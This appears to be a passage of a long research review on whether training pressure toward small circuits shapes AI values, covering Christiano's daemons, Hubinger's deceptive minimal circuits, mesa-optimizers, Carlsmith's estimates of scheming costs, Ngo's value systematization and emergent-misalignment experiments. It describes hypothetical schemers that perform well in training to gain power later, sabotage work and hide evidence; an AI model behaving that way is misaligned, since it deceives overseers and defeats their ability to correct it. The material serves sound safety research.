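| Training stops too early | Continue with the same data and settings | Overlapping rules merge |
| The gradient vanishes | Strengthen weight decay in a trained network | Rules merge, although longer training alone had no effect |
| Spare capacity | Train narrower networks to the same accuracy | Fewer duplicates |
| Rare inputs | Show rare cases more often in a dataset of the same size | Gaps in the general rule close |
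| Order of learning | Present the same examples in a different order | A different structure at the end |

The experiments would have to measure the network's internal structure as well as its accuracy, since the two skull networks have identical outputs. Wang and colleagues ran some comparisons of this kind for composition and found that a higher share of two-step facts and stronger weight decay both made the network generalise sooner. Neither a larger dataset in the same proportions nor two million steps of training helped with the reserved facts.

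### Disorderly, or not yet understood?

A network may contain a compact rule even if researchers look for one and don't find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how hard such searches are in plain feedforward networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They define a circuit as a subset of the network's units, and call it sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when it runs alone.

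A circuit is minimal if removing any unit breaks it, and minimum if no other circuit for the task has fewer units. Suppose that unit A can do a task alone, and that units B and C can do it together. B and C form a minimal circuit, since removing either one breaks it, but A alone is half the size. A researcher who deletes units one by one could delete A first and be left with B and C, without learning that a smaller circuit existed.

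Finding a minimum circuit is NP-hard, as is the Minimum Circuit Size Problem for functions with several outputs. Many of the searches that Adolfi and colleagues studied stay hard even when the network's depth or other features are limited, and they have no efficient approximate solution. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder than finding one that works for a particular input, so a circuit can look right in tests and fail on other inputs.

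They did find efficient methods for the more modest goal of identifying a sufficient circuit that contains at least one indispensable unit. The hardness results apply to worst cases, and real networks may be easier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites their work and aims for automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

A minimum circuit in this sense contains only units that the network already has, so a different network, or a Boolean circuit designed from scratch, might be far smaller. The 200 units per layer that Nikankin and colleagues found are therefore only an upper limit on the number needed to do the sums.

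Their heuristics might also be part of a more general method. In 2024, Zhou and co-authors found that language models trained further on addition represented numbers with waves of different lengths, as the trigonometric rule for modular addition does. A wave that repeats every ten numbers separates answers by their last digit, and a very long wave separates one range of answers from another. Someone who examined one unit at a time could see such a method as a collection of rules about remainders and ranges. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of a more complex mechanism, and the models' mistakes show that they do not use an exact algorithm.

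The evidence from behaviour is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't depend on interpreting circuits. The composition network scored zero on the reserved facts, and the orbit network's answers fitted a different law for each sample. These failures show that neither network applied a general rule, but they don't show how large the networks' circuits are. In the skull experiment, researchers could inspect every unit and compare the network with a simpler one that had the same outputs. Nobody has such a counterpart for a large language model, so its structure may look unsystematised only because researchers don't yet understand it.

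## Whether the smallest circuit can contain goals of its own

Even if training did find the smallest circuit for a task, that circuit might not be safe to rely on, a possibility the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) raised in *Open question*. Suppose we search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and use it to predict the future. We might find one that contains what he called a daemon, a goal-directed part that predicts well only because this serves some other end. For example, it might have inferred that people keep only good predictors. Under different conditions, it might stop predicting well and give whatever answers serve its own goals.

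Christiano was fairly sure that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff's method of prediction, which favours short programs and gives them unlimited time to run. He suspected selecting only for efficient computation would avoid them, so he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting his own behaviour to some level of accuracy, could be a daemon. He didn't think the answer itself mattered much, because practical training methods also favour short descriptions, but he hoped studying an unusually clean case would help people develop better concepts.

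### The argument from dead weight

A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and as long as it is solving the problem, it always concludes that it should. A circuit with that conclusion built in can make the same predictions without the reasoning, so it needs fewer gates, and it cannot decide to stop predicting well.

This is the replacement of constants described earlier. If 5,000 of a circuit's 1,000,000 gates only compute whether to predict well, and they output 1 on every input the task covers, a constant 1 can replace them.

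The argument shows that no wire in a smallest circuit carries a constant "yes". But a daemon's decision might be spread over many gates that all vary with the input and also help to make the predictions. Christiano lists this as one of two difficulties. The other is that nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, or of optimisation.

The natural way to prove his conjecture would be to describe a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit for the same problem. But cryptographic obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that it computes the same function, but nobody can efficiently work out how it does so. No efficient procedure could turn a daemon obfuscated this way into the smaller circuit.

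A commenter correctly objected that the procedure doesn't have to be efficient, because the conjecture only says that a smaller circuit exists. Obfuscation also usually makes circuits much larger, so an obfuscated daemon is unlikely to be the smallest circuit. But most obvious proofs would provide an efficient procedure, so they can't work, and nobody has suggested a good alternative.

Another commenter noticed that the intuition also applies to harmless motives. If part of a circuit aimed to predict accurately with as little computation as possible, its reasoning about how to save computation would be unnecessary too, so a smaller circuit would leave that reasoning out.

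### Agents that come with the task

Several commenters proposed counterexamples. In one, the task is to predict what Paul will say after thinking about a question for n steps, where n is at most k. A straightforward circuit chains k copies of a one-step simulation of Paul, then uses a selector to pick his answer after step n.

Suppose that Paul, who knows n, always has his answer by step n and doesn't change it afterwards. The last copy then has the right answer for every n, so the circuit doesn't need the selector. If each step takes a million gates, k is 100 and the answer has 20 bits, the selector takes about 6,000 gates out of 100 million. Removing it saves only 0.006%, but that still means the circuit with the selector isn't the smallest.

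Without the selector, the simulated Paul always gets all 100 steps. He could keep his answers fixed on any question that might come up in training, and use the spare steps to pursue a plan of his own on questions he recognises as different.

Someone replied that a single step of simulation should then be enough, since the answer never changes. This is right if Paul doesn't know n, because his answer after one step would have to match his answer after 100. If he does know n, he can think for all n steps before settling on an answer, so one copy is too few. The example still doesn't prove that the chained circuit is the smallest, because it only shows that the circuit is smaller than one alternative, and an entirely different circuit might be smaller than both.

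The second counterexample is a series of games in which we train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves. The circuit might have to contain a model of the opponent, which is an adversarial agent, but this is hardly surprising when the task is to predict one. The commenter therefore added that the later games differ from the training games, and that the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent plays a strategy whose best reply it can beat later, so we win the training games but lose the later ones.

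This counterexample works only if the opponent's play in training is so complicated that the smallest circuit that predicts it repeats the opponent's own reasoning. Suppose that in rock, paper, scissors, an opponent plays rock throughout training, so that we learn to play paper, and then switches to scissors. The smallest circuit that predicts "rock" every time has no gates, so it contains no agent.

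As a third example, suppose a chess player makes the best move 95% of the time and blunders at random otherwise, and we want a circuit that predicts the player's move 90% of the time. Storing the blunders would take extra gates, so the smallest circuit probably leaves them out. It would play better than the person it predicts. Whether it counts as a daemon depends on the definition, because it pursues the player's goals more effectively than the task requires but has no ulterior motive.

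### A circuit that learns

The best-known counterexample doesn't ask the circuit to predict an agent. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that a smallest circuit might run a learning algorithm, and that the learning algorithm might produce something with goals of its own. He calls a circuit deceptive if, on at least one input, it generalises in a way that produces a malign failure. His argument has two premises:

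1. There is some set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score, B, does machine learning. It searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it. An example of such a task is "classify this image according to this training data", where the training data are part of the input.
2. On at least one of those tasks, the policy that it finds and runs is deceptive.

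Hubinger then combines the tasks into one. The combined task begins by picking one of the N original tasks at random, each with the same probability, and continues exactly as that task would. For any circuit,

score on the combined task = (score on task 1 + … + score on task N) / N

A circuit therefore scores at least B on the combined task exactly when it averages at least B on the separate tasks. The smallest circuit is the same in both cases, so it still does machine learning and is still deceptive on the bad task. If the premises are true, there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

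The mathematics is sound, but the argument depends mostly on its premises. As a commenter pointed out, the proof uses neither the meaning of "deceptive", which could stand for any property, nor the fact that the circuit performs a search. It shows that a question about sets of tasks is equivalent to a question about single tasks.

An immediate objection to the first premise was that a smallest circuit omits all unnecessary computation, so it would not need to learn a policy that could be built in. People use machine learning because they can't write the program directly, not because learning takes the least computation. A circuit for several tasks could identify the task and then run the matching policy.

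Hubinger had partly answered this in a footnote. For a few tasks, the smallest circuit is probably a lookup table. But the table grows with every task while the learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough tasks, the algorithm is smaller.

Parity is an example that supports his point. Suppose that each task hides a different subset of 20 bits, and the circuit has to give a new string's parity over that subset. Its input is the new string and 30 labelled examples, 650 bits in total. A full table would need 2^650 rows, so a small circuit has to learn from the examples in its input. A circuit that does this by Gaussian elimination needs on the order of 100,000 gates.

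But this circuit doesn't compare candidate policies, and the rule it learns is a parity, which has no goals. So learning inside a circuit doesn't establish the second premise. Hubinger supports that premise with a chain of conjectures. Real data mostly follow simple patterns, so a fast learning method has to favour simple policies. The simplest policy for a sufficiently complex task is probably an optimiser with a simple objective, and most simple objectives are not ones people would have chosen.

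The chain works because the fastest way to find a policy may not find the fastest policy. The outer circuit is as small as possible, but it selects its inner policy by some other standard, so the inner policy can contain the kind of reasoning that a smallest circuit would leave out. Hubinger calls this the problem of forwarding the guarantee.

He also says that his example doesn't extend straightforwardly to real machine learning. Vendrov's argument against inner search, covered in the discussion of stored answers, would undercut the first premise for networks that run each layer once. Vendrov thought someone could probably adapt the construction from circuit size to weight norm, so he disagreed with the premise and not with the proof.

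### Cause or bystander

Christiano found Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. In 2021 he proposed a narrower question, asking whether the search for small circuits can itself cause deceptive behaviour or whether the problem always comes from something else that the search fails to prevent.

In most of the examples, the problem comes from something other than making the circuit small. The game-playing circuit gets its goals from the opponent, and Hubinger's circuit gets them from the learning that takes place inside it. The chained simulation is less clear. Its goals are Paul's, but he has spare steps to act on them only because leaving out the selector saves gates.

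The distinction matters because, if the search for small circuits is harmless in itself, penalising computation could still be part of a solution, provided the inner search followed the same precautions as the outer one. Christiano described how training might bring this about. Suppose a safe kind of search produces a model M, which then runs an unsafe search to find a forecaster, X. A person has to judge X's forecast without being able to check it. If safe search works just as well, M could have used it to find a different forecaster, X*. Where X and X* disagree, a person who understands why the safe search is safe would trust X* more. Training on that person's judgements would therefore push M towards safe search.

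Christiano said it was totally unclear whether a penalty on computation could be applied at every level like this. But he thought the idea plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample was no reason to abandon it.

### Goals as stored results

The dead-weight argument covers only one kind of goal. A commenter asked what the smallest circuit would look like if it had to do as well as people at passing on their genes, in some range of environments. Working out every action from the aim of spreading genes would take an enormous amount of computation. Building in the subgoals that usually serve that aim, such as eating tasty food and making friends, would take less. The circuit would then keep pursuing those subgoals in other environments, where they might no longer help.

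Christiano agreed that this was important, and distinguished two kinds of daemon. A *downstream* daemon does the task well as a means to some further goal. An *upstream* daemon pursues something that normally leads to doing the task well, as eating leads to survival. His dead-weight argument plausibly applies only to the downstream kind. He had usually thought of upstream daemons as much more likely but much easier to deal with, since testing in a wider range of cases should expose them.

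Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) discussed the same trade-off at length in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They replaced "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer", partly because the older word made people think of human-like beings. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The term is broader than Christiano's because a mesa-optimizer needn't have an ulterior motive.

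*Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts that a penalty on description length would favour mesa-optimizers, because search algorithms are compact. A penalty on running time should work against them, because using rules of thumb prepared during training takes less computation than searching each time. The paper therefore offers a conjecture, which it labels speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

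However, they warned that if a mesa-optimizer does arise, a time penalty also favours giving it precomputed subgoals instead of the objective that the developers intended. They give the example of a child who cares only about spreading genes. This child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who wants to avoid pain can tell at once that it is bad.

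The two arguments are the same in terms of gates. If the conclusion "avoid injury" holds in every situation the task covers, a small circuit can store it as a constant and leave out the reasoning behind it. This removes a hidden motive for predicting well, but also the link between a useful subgoal and its original purpose. Hubinger and colleagues expect more pressure towards such subgoals in complex environments, where precomputing them saves more work, if the link between subgoal and purpose is stable during training.

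### What a hidden motive would cost

Large networks are not smallest circuits, so it matters how much extra computation a hidden motive would need in practice. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* examines this question for "schemers", models that perform well in training because they expect this to help them gain power later. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, which summarises a 2022 argument by Hubinger, such models are simpler than truly aligned ones but slower. Carlsmith tried to estimate the size of both differences.

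The simplicity argument is that almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to perform well in training, so training can select whichever goal is easiest to represent. Carlsmith first estimates an upper limit on how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

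The real saving is probably much smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to appear honest. It saves only on the parameters that turn an existing concept into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to specify any of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most 50 parameters.

A schemer, however, has to do extra reasoning. It has to work out that good performance serves its goal and keep checking whether the time has come to act. Some schemers might also sabotage their work in the meantime and hide the evidence. To illustrate the first task alone, Carlsmith imagines a network that takes up to 10,000 sequential steps per input and spends ten of them, or 0.1%, on deciding to perform well.

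| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Representing a concept such as honesty | At most 1,000,000 of a trillion parameters | 0.0001% |
| Pointing to an existing concept as a goal | At most 50 of a trillion parameters | 0.000000005% |
| Deciding to play along | 10 of 10,000 steps | 0.1% |

The extra reasoning takes up a share a thousand times as large as the first saving and 20 million times as large as the second. Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, though he calls the calculation very initial and hazy. The shares are of different resources, and nobody knows their relative importance in training.

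The gap looks smaller when measured in gates. The ten steps are 0.1% of the network only if the reasoning uses all the units at each step. If it uses a thousandth of them, and the rest continue with the task, its share falls to 0.0001%, the same as the larger saving on goals. Carlsmith lists parallel processing, recurrence and memory among the things his estimate leaves out. He also notes that the extra reasoning might need its own parameters, which would cancel some of the advantage in simplicity.

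A model with memory, or one that stored the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights, wouldn't have to repeat the reasoning for every input. But the stored conclusion might take up as much space as the simpler goal had saved. Carlsmith adds that once the stored conclusion produced the good behaviour, training might keep it and discard the goal that led to it. This is Christiano's dead-weight argument, with gradient descent removing the dead weight. The reasoning about when to act is harder to store because the answer depends on the situation.

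Carlsmith also points out an odd consequence of the simplicity argument. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, and the path training took didn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen just because that goal was the simplest. He doubts predictions like this. In most accounts of schemers, their goals have some connection to their training, which suggests that the people who propose these accounts don't expect simplicity alone to determine the goals.

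Developers could try to make hidden reasoning harder, for example by giving models less time or by making them plan in writing that people can read. Hubinger thought that a strong enough bias against computation would make models uncompetitive. Carlsmith replies that a weak bias might be enough if the disadvantage of the extra reasoning is really much larger than the advantage of a simpler goal.

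But he also thinks that both effects could easily be too small to notice, and that choices such as when to stop training, or how much room a model has to write out its reasoning, might matter more. Shaw and colleagues' parity runs support this caution, because training from random weights ended far from the shortest description even though the objective rewarded short ones. Those networks were small, and other methods may do better, but a process that leaves so much excess can't be relied on to remove a part that takes up a thousandth of a network, let alone a millionth.

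## The argument that values will be simplified too

The fourth premise of the small-circuit argument is that a network stores its values in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and that training simplifies them in the same way. If so, a model that starts with many separate preferences should end up with a few broad ones. But a small circuit for a whole task doesn't have to contain simple values. Whether it does depends largely on what else the network needs to act on them.

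### What coherence means

An agent's values are coherent if it makes the same trade-off whenever the same things are at stake, relies on few special cases, and has answers for new situations. If an assistant will spend ten minutes of a user's time to avoid a small breach of privacy, but makes the opposite choice when the user rewords the request, its trade-offs aren't stable. An assistant with a ranked list of 1,000 rules could have stable trade-offs but no answer when none of the rules applies.

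Coherent values aren't necessarily good. An assistant that cared only about its developer's profits could be entirely coherent, while most decent people are not.

Coherence can also describe either behaviour or what produces it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes two approaches to goals. Some researchers attribute goals to a system when this helps predict its behaviour, while others look for a distinct internal state behind each goal. The paper argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Ngo's account is about how an agent represents its values, so it concerns internal states.

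### Simplicity against conservatism

In *Value systematization*, Ngo separates values from goals and strategies. Values are concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves, such as happiness or freedom. Goals are outcomes that realise those values, such as a successful career. Strategies are ways of reaching goals, and an agent usually drops a strategy that stops being useful. He sees no sharp line between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means, and he uses "goals" for the cases in between.

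His clearest example of value systematisation is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare and treat honesty, for example, as a means to it. In a milder case, someone's separate worries about damage to nature turn into a general commitment to environmentalism. However, people rarely systematise their taste in food.

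The pressure toward simpler values competes with conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values and goals. Unlike beliefs, which have to fit the evidence, new values only have to fit the agent's old ones. Utilitarianism fits existing values badly in places, which is why Ngo thinks it appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism.

He expects AI models to learn their first values from whatever earns reward in training. Users would approve of some, such as obedience, and approve of others, such as curiosity, only in some contexts. They might also reward bad values by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without being so. He expects models with this mixture to behave acceptably, because extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of their values. He worries that a model might then systematise curiosity and a liking for new tools into "gaining power over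 the world". But it might also combine obedience and human morality into doing what people would ideally have wanted.

Ngo suggests several sources for each pressure:

| Source | Toward simplicity | Toward conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | A bias toward simple solutions, which weight decay strengthens | Small steps change values slowly, and early layers may be harder to change |
| Developers | They add penalties on complexity to help models generalise | They may prevent large shifts, which make behaviour unreliable |
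| The model's reasoning | It may favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify | It may resist changes that its present values count as bad |

He doesn't think the distance the weights have moved is a good measure of conservatism. Systematisation could leave most goals in place but change which ones are ends and which are means.

Ngo also expects early general-purpose AIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains have much tighter limits on size and data and so need simple values more. Spare capacity may also be why networks keep overlapping rules for arithmetic, though the evidence is mixed.

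### Values can also get narrower

Ngo calls the opposite process, in which values become more specific, value concretisation. Suppose a model has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it only in settings where money is the sole resource. Valuing money now earns just as much reward as valuing resources in general. If "money" is simpler to represent than "resources", the broader value may disappear.

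Simplifying values could reduce the risk of deception. A model that behaves well only to serve a hidden goal might lose that goal if the goal rarely affects its actions, because caring directly about good behaviour could be simpler. Christiano's dead-weight argument uses the same logic.

Ngo adds that systematisation might lead to concretisation. If a model merges all but one of its values, the one left over becomes disproportionately complex, so discarding it would considerably simplify the model's values as a whole. In an invented example, a model has ten values of 500 bits each and merges nine of them into one value of 500 bits. The tenth value's share of the total rises from 10% to 50%, but discarding it saves 500 bits both before and after the merger. Weight decay penalises absolute size, not share, so the leftover value would come under more pressure only if the model had an additional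 preference for having few values.

### Why speed dropped out

Ngo once described systematisation as a trade-off between simplicity and speed. A broad value takes more work to apply, since a utilitarian who reasoned from first principles would have to estimate the effects of every action on everyone's welfare. Ngo gave up this view because an agent can do the reasoning once, store the resulting instrumental goals (such as keeping promises) and follow them in most cases. Unsystematic values can also be slow to apply. People who follow several moral rules may have no way to decide what to do when two rules conflict, and religious scholars can debate for centuries how an old rule applies to modern life.

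This argument is convincing for an agent that can stop to think, but less so for a single pass through a network. In the discussion under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one participant notes that a transformer's depth strictly limits how many steps it can run in sequence, and that SGD may favour shorter computations within that limit. Stored goals also take up space, which offsets some of the space a simple value saves.

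### Two hundred rules or one broad value

An invented example shows what the step from compact circuits to compact values requires. Suppose a network could handle every situation in its training data with 200 separate rules of 50 bits each, or 10,000 bits in total. It could also handle them with one broad value of 500 bits, plus a planner that works out which action best serves it.

If the network already has a suitable planner for other purposes, the broad value adds only 500 bits, one-twentieth of the 10,000 bits the rules take. If the network has to build the planner for this purpose, which takes 20,000 bits, the broad value takes 20,500 bits in total and the rules are more compact. If part of a planner is already in place, the broad value is more compact only if the missing part takes fewer than 9,500 bits.

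Now suppose the broad value gives the wrong answer in 40 training situations, so the network has to store 40 exceptions of 50 bits each. Suppose also that 60 cached subgoals of 50 bits each would cover everything in training.

| What the network stores | Planner already exists | Planner has to be built |
|---|---|---|
| 200 rules | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Broad value | 500 | 20,500 |
| Broad value and 40 exceptions | 2,500 | 22,500 |
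| Broad value and 60 cached subgoals | 3,500 | 23,500 |
| The 60 cached subgoals alone | 3,000 | 3,000 |

With an existing planner, the smallest option in the table that gets every training situation right is the broad value with its 40 exceptions, which is hardly a systematic set of values. If the broad value needed more than 50 exceptions, the list of 60 subgoals would take fewer bits. Without an existing planner, the smallest option in the table is the list of subgoals, which includes no broad value.

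A new planner compares less favorably with a set of rules when size is measured in gates instead of bits. If the planner compares 1,000 options and takes 1,000 gates to evaluate each one, a circuit without loops needs about a million gates, while 200 rules of 500 gates each need only 100,000. Even an existing planner might need to be duplicated if it is in the wrong layers. Wang and colleagues' composition network had to store a second copy of its facts because the upper layers couldn't use the copy in the lower ones.

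A language model may already have the planner. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, published in February 2026, describes language models as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits are a key influence on how the AI assistant behaves. If this is right, learning to predict text has already given the model much of the machinery for working out what a person with given traits would do. Using that machinery to pursue a broad value could then require little additional circuitry. But using it to act like an ordinary, decent person, whose values are not systematic, could require just as little.

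The saving in the example is also tiny compared with a large model. At two bits per parameter, saving 9,500 bits frees 4,750 parameters, or about 0.0000005% of a trillion-parameter model. The pressure to simplify remains, because weight decay shrinks each useless weight at the same rate whatever the model's size. But the 200 rules are useful as long as they produce right answers. Before weight decay can remove them, another mechanism has to produce those answers, and the saving may be too small to steer training toward building one.

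Ngo himself doubted that simpler values make the whole model simpler, because of added complexity like the planner's. He guessed that resolving this doubt would take a more sophisticated notion of simplicity. When a commenter under *Value systematization* objected that general relativity isn't simpler than Newton's mechanics, Ngo replied that it is simpler than Newton's mechanics plus special adjustments for Mercury's orbit. He was also considering "well-foundedness", the ability to derive everything from a small set of premises, as an alternative to simplicity.

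That change would weaken the connection to small circuits. A model that derived all its choices from one principle could be larger than one with a list of rules, so theorems about small weights and small circuits would give no reason to expect the single-principle model.

### Coherent behaviour from stored rules

In the last row of the table, the network has neither a planner nor a broad value. Caching subgoals saves gates only if the circuit can leave out some of the gates that would otherwise derive them. If the cached subgoals cover every situation in the task, the circuit can leave out all of those gates.

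Suppose the 60 subgoals all follow from concern for users' long-term welfare. In every training situation, the network then makes the same trade-offs as an agent that reasons from that concern, so a tester who used only those situations could not tell them apart. The two might differ in a new situation, where the agent could work out an answer but the network would have to apply its nearest stored subgoal, even if it was unsuitable.

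Conversely, consistent results do not show that a mind is orderly. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making* …, it may be reasonable to talk about an AI as if it were pursuing an objective even when it is in fact "a giant kludgey mess". Its behaviour could then change unpredictably as the mess becomes more orderly.

### Why would an agent swap its values?

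Thane Ruthenis, who once held a view almost identical to Ngo's, disputes the mechanism in an exchange under *Value systematization*. Suppose an agent values X, Y and Z, and a simpler value, W, generates all three. Adopting W changes nothing if it leads to exactly the same actions, and if it leads to different ones, an agent that cares about X, Y and Z has good reason to refuse. The agent might use W as a shortcut for quick decisions, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. For systematisation to go further, the agent would need a separate desire for simple values, strong enough to override its other values.

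Ruthenis also argues that the human examples are not evidence about gradient descent, because people systematise their values mostly when they deliberately do moral philosophy, and nobody trains a brain the way developers train a network. Another commenter suggested that this habit is partly cultural, and that people learn to systematise from science before applying the method to morality. He cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's observation that educated Westerners are especially inclined to demand justifications for moral rules.

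This is a good reason not to treat utilitarians as evidence about weight decay, but it doesn't show that training can't simplify values. Suppose a network could get the same training results with W and smaller weights, and training could reach that solution. The model's attachment to X, Y and Z would then protect them only if it affected the training itself. Evidence for this kind of simplification has to come from networks, as it does for grokking.

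Ruthenis offers a different explanation for what people do. We understand the world at several levels, from individuals to groups to countries, and each higher level has fewer things in it. Someone who cares about Bob and Alice but has to plan for a whole country will translate those values into caring about people in general. The translation starts as a shortcut, but people, unlike a perfect reasoner, forget that and come to value the higher-level thing for itself.

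Ngo replied that learning a higher-level idea often changes the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague notion that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. Evolutionary theory replaced that notion with a better-defined concept rather than just summarising it. Values can be vague in the same way. Someone who believes lying is wrong may not have settled what counts as a lie or what to do when honesty conflicts with loyalty. A more general value would provide answers.

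Ruthenis and Ngo tested this argument on a deliberately artificial case, a person who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute. Ruthenis argued that learning what the whole machine does gives this person no reason to want anything else. Ngo imagined that the gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms, leaving no clear line between "this gear" and some other gear. He suggested that "the gear that moves the piston" might still be well defined, and that the person could find it simpler to value that. Ruthenis thought this person would only be discovering what they had valued all along.

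Ngo and Ruthenis agreed on more than this suggests. Ngo concluded only that agents will systematise their values to the extent that they value simplicity, or want clear preferences over a wide range of situations but lack the concepts for them. Ruthenis accepted that this can happen but doubted that the desire for simplicity is usually strong, since having no values at all would be simplest. A third commenter asked why an agent couldn't follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people often do. The training loss penalises a network for doing this only if the training data contain conflicts that the network resolves badly.

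### Skills that grow by exceptions

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thinks an agent can settle such conflicts without a general principle by adding special cases, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y". Each new case slightly changes what the two rules mean. Skills often develop this way, as experts' rules become more fine-grained and intuitive and gain more exceptions. Sotala quotes the chess player Josh Waitzkin, who learned fixed values for the pieces as a beginner and later found that a piece's power depends on what surrounds it.

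Someone pointed out in reply that chess does have one correct systematisation, which is to win the game. Sotala answered that the learning process only needs feedback about which choice was better, and works the same way whether that feedback comes from a lost game or from someone's feeling about a moral choice. The chess network that plays without a search program somewhat supports his answer, since it must have learned many partial patterns from an engine that plays to win.

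The number of bits needed for exceptions depends on how often rules conflict. In the invented example, 200 rules form 19,900 pairs. If 1% of the pairs conflict and each conflict needs a special case of 50 bits, the exceptions add 9,950 bits. That brings the total to 19,950, still just below the 20,500 for the broad value with a new planner. If 2% of the pairs conflict, the total rises to 29,900 bits, and the broad value is smaller even with the planner included. So Sotala's process can be the more compact one when conflicts are rare, but the comparison shifts toward Ngo's as a model meets more of them. However, only conflicts that come up in training add bits, and a network may be able to adjust a rule's boundary with fewer than 50.

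### Many motives at once

The "shard" view of AI motivation holds that a model's motives are semi-separate parts, or shards, each active in certain contexts, that negotiate over what the model does. Ngo is sympathetic to this view but thinks it overlooks how a coalition of shards can leave others with almost no power. For instance, someone might value honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and then lie whenever it is useful.

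Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from December 2025, includes a newer version of the shard view, in which reward "chisels" a combination of context-dependent patterns into a model. It lists this alongside rival predictions, such as that models will pursue reward itself or some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each prediction is justified on the grounds that a model with those motives would do very well in training. We therefore can't infer from good performance whether a model has one broad value or many narrow ones. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasises that motives with identical effects in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motives, which is the route to systematisation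 that Ruthenis found most plausible in people.

There may not even be a separate component for each value. *Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that no single piece of brain matter, concept or plan makes up a human value. Someone who meets an old friend may briefly feel warmth, but that feeling alone usually doesn't bring back the friendship, which also depended on shared habits. tsvibt leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate. If values in networks are spread out like this, training has no 500-bit item to swap in, and changing a value means changing many parts that also serve other functions.

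Ngo has since given conservatism a larger role. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another, and the wish to systematise as one of those subagents. Perfect conservatism would have drawbacks. A medieval believer whose highest goal was to get their soul into heaven might learn that there are no souls. They could then keep the goal only by acting on elaborate hypotheticals in which heaven exists. Dropping the goal would be more sensible, as would adapting it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive.

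On this account, an agent's final values depend heavily on its initial ones, because goals that gain influence early can keep it. An agent with one extremely simple value is the limiting case, in which the agent's wish to systematise has unlimited bargaining power. Ngo calls the idea speculative. It assumes that goals can protect themselves and that a model can influence its own training, for example by choosing the data or how it explores.

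By February 2026, in *Distributed vs centralized agents*, Ngo was associating coherence with the efficiency of centralised agents. He described agents made of more independent parts as less efficient but more robust in unpredicted situations. He wants to describe agents with both strengths but doesn't yet have a formal definition of robustness.

In the discussion there, he also rejects the idea that rules such as honesty are always stored conclusions from some deeper value. He thinks a group instead programs them into its members, for instance through reinforcement learning (training by reward). Unlike a stored conclusion, which no longer serves its purpose if the value behind it changes, a programmed rule never depended on such a value. If developers train a model to be honest this way, it might have no broader value that includes honesty as a special case.

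## What experiments show about the values of current models

Suppose developers use only medical questions to train a model to give bad advice. The model could learn a narrow rule, "give bad advice about medicine", or a general one, "give bad advice". A component that checked the topic would always have the same output during training, so the smallest circuit would not include it. If training favours the smallest change to a network, the bad behaviour should spread far beyond medicine. Such training is therefore a fairly direct test of the premise that training simplifies values in the same way as other things a network learns.

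### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The behaviour does spread. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another language model to judge the answers.

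The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the users in the training data had explicitly asked for flawed code, for example for teaching. Because the flawed code was the same in the last case, they suspect that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal.

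*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) compared general and narrow solutions directly. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026), the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. The small-circuit argument would predict this. As in modular addition, weight decay would favour the general solution if it needed smaller weights than a change limited to one topic. Stability matters too, because a solution that small disturbances ruin is at best a weak attractor.

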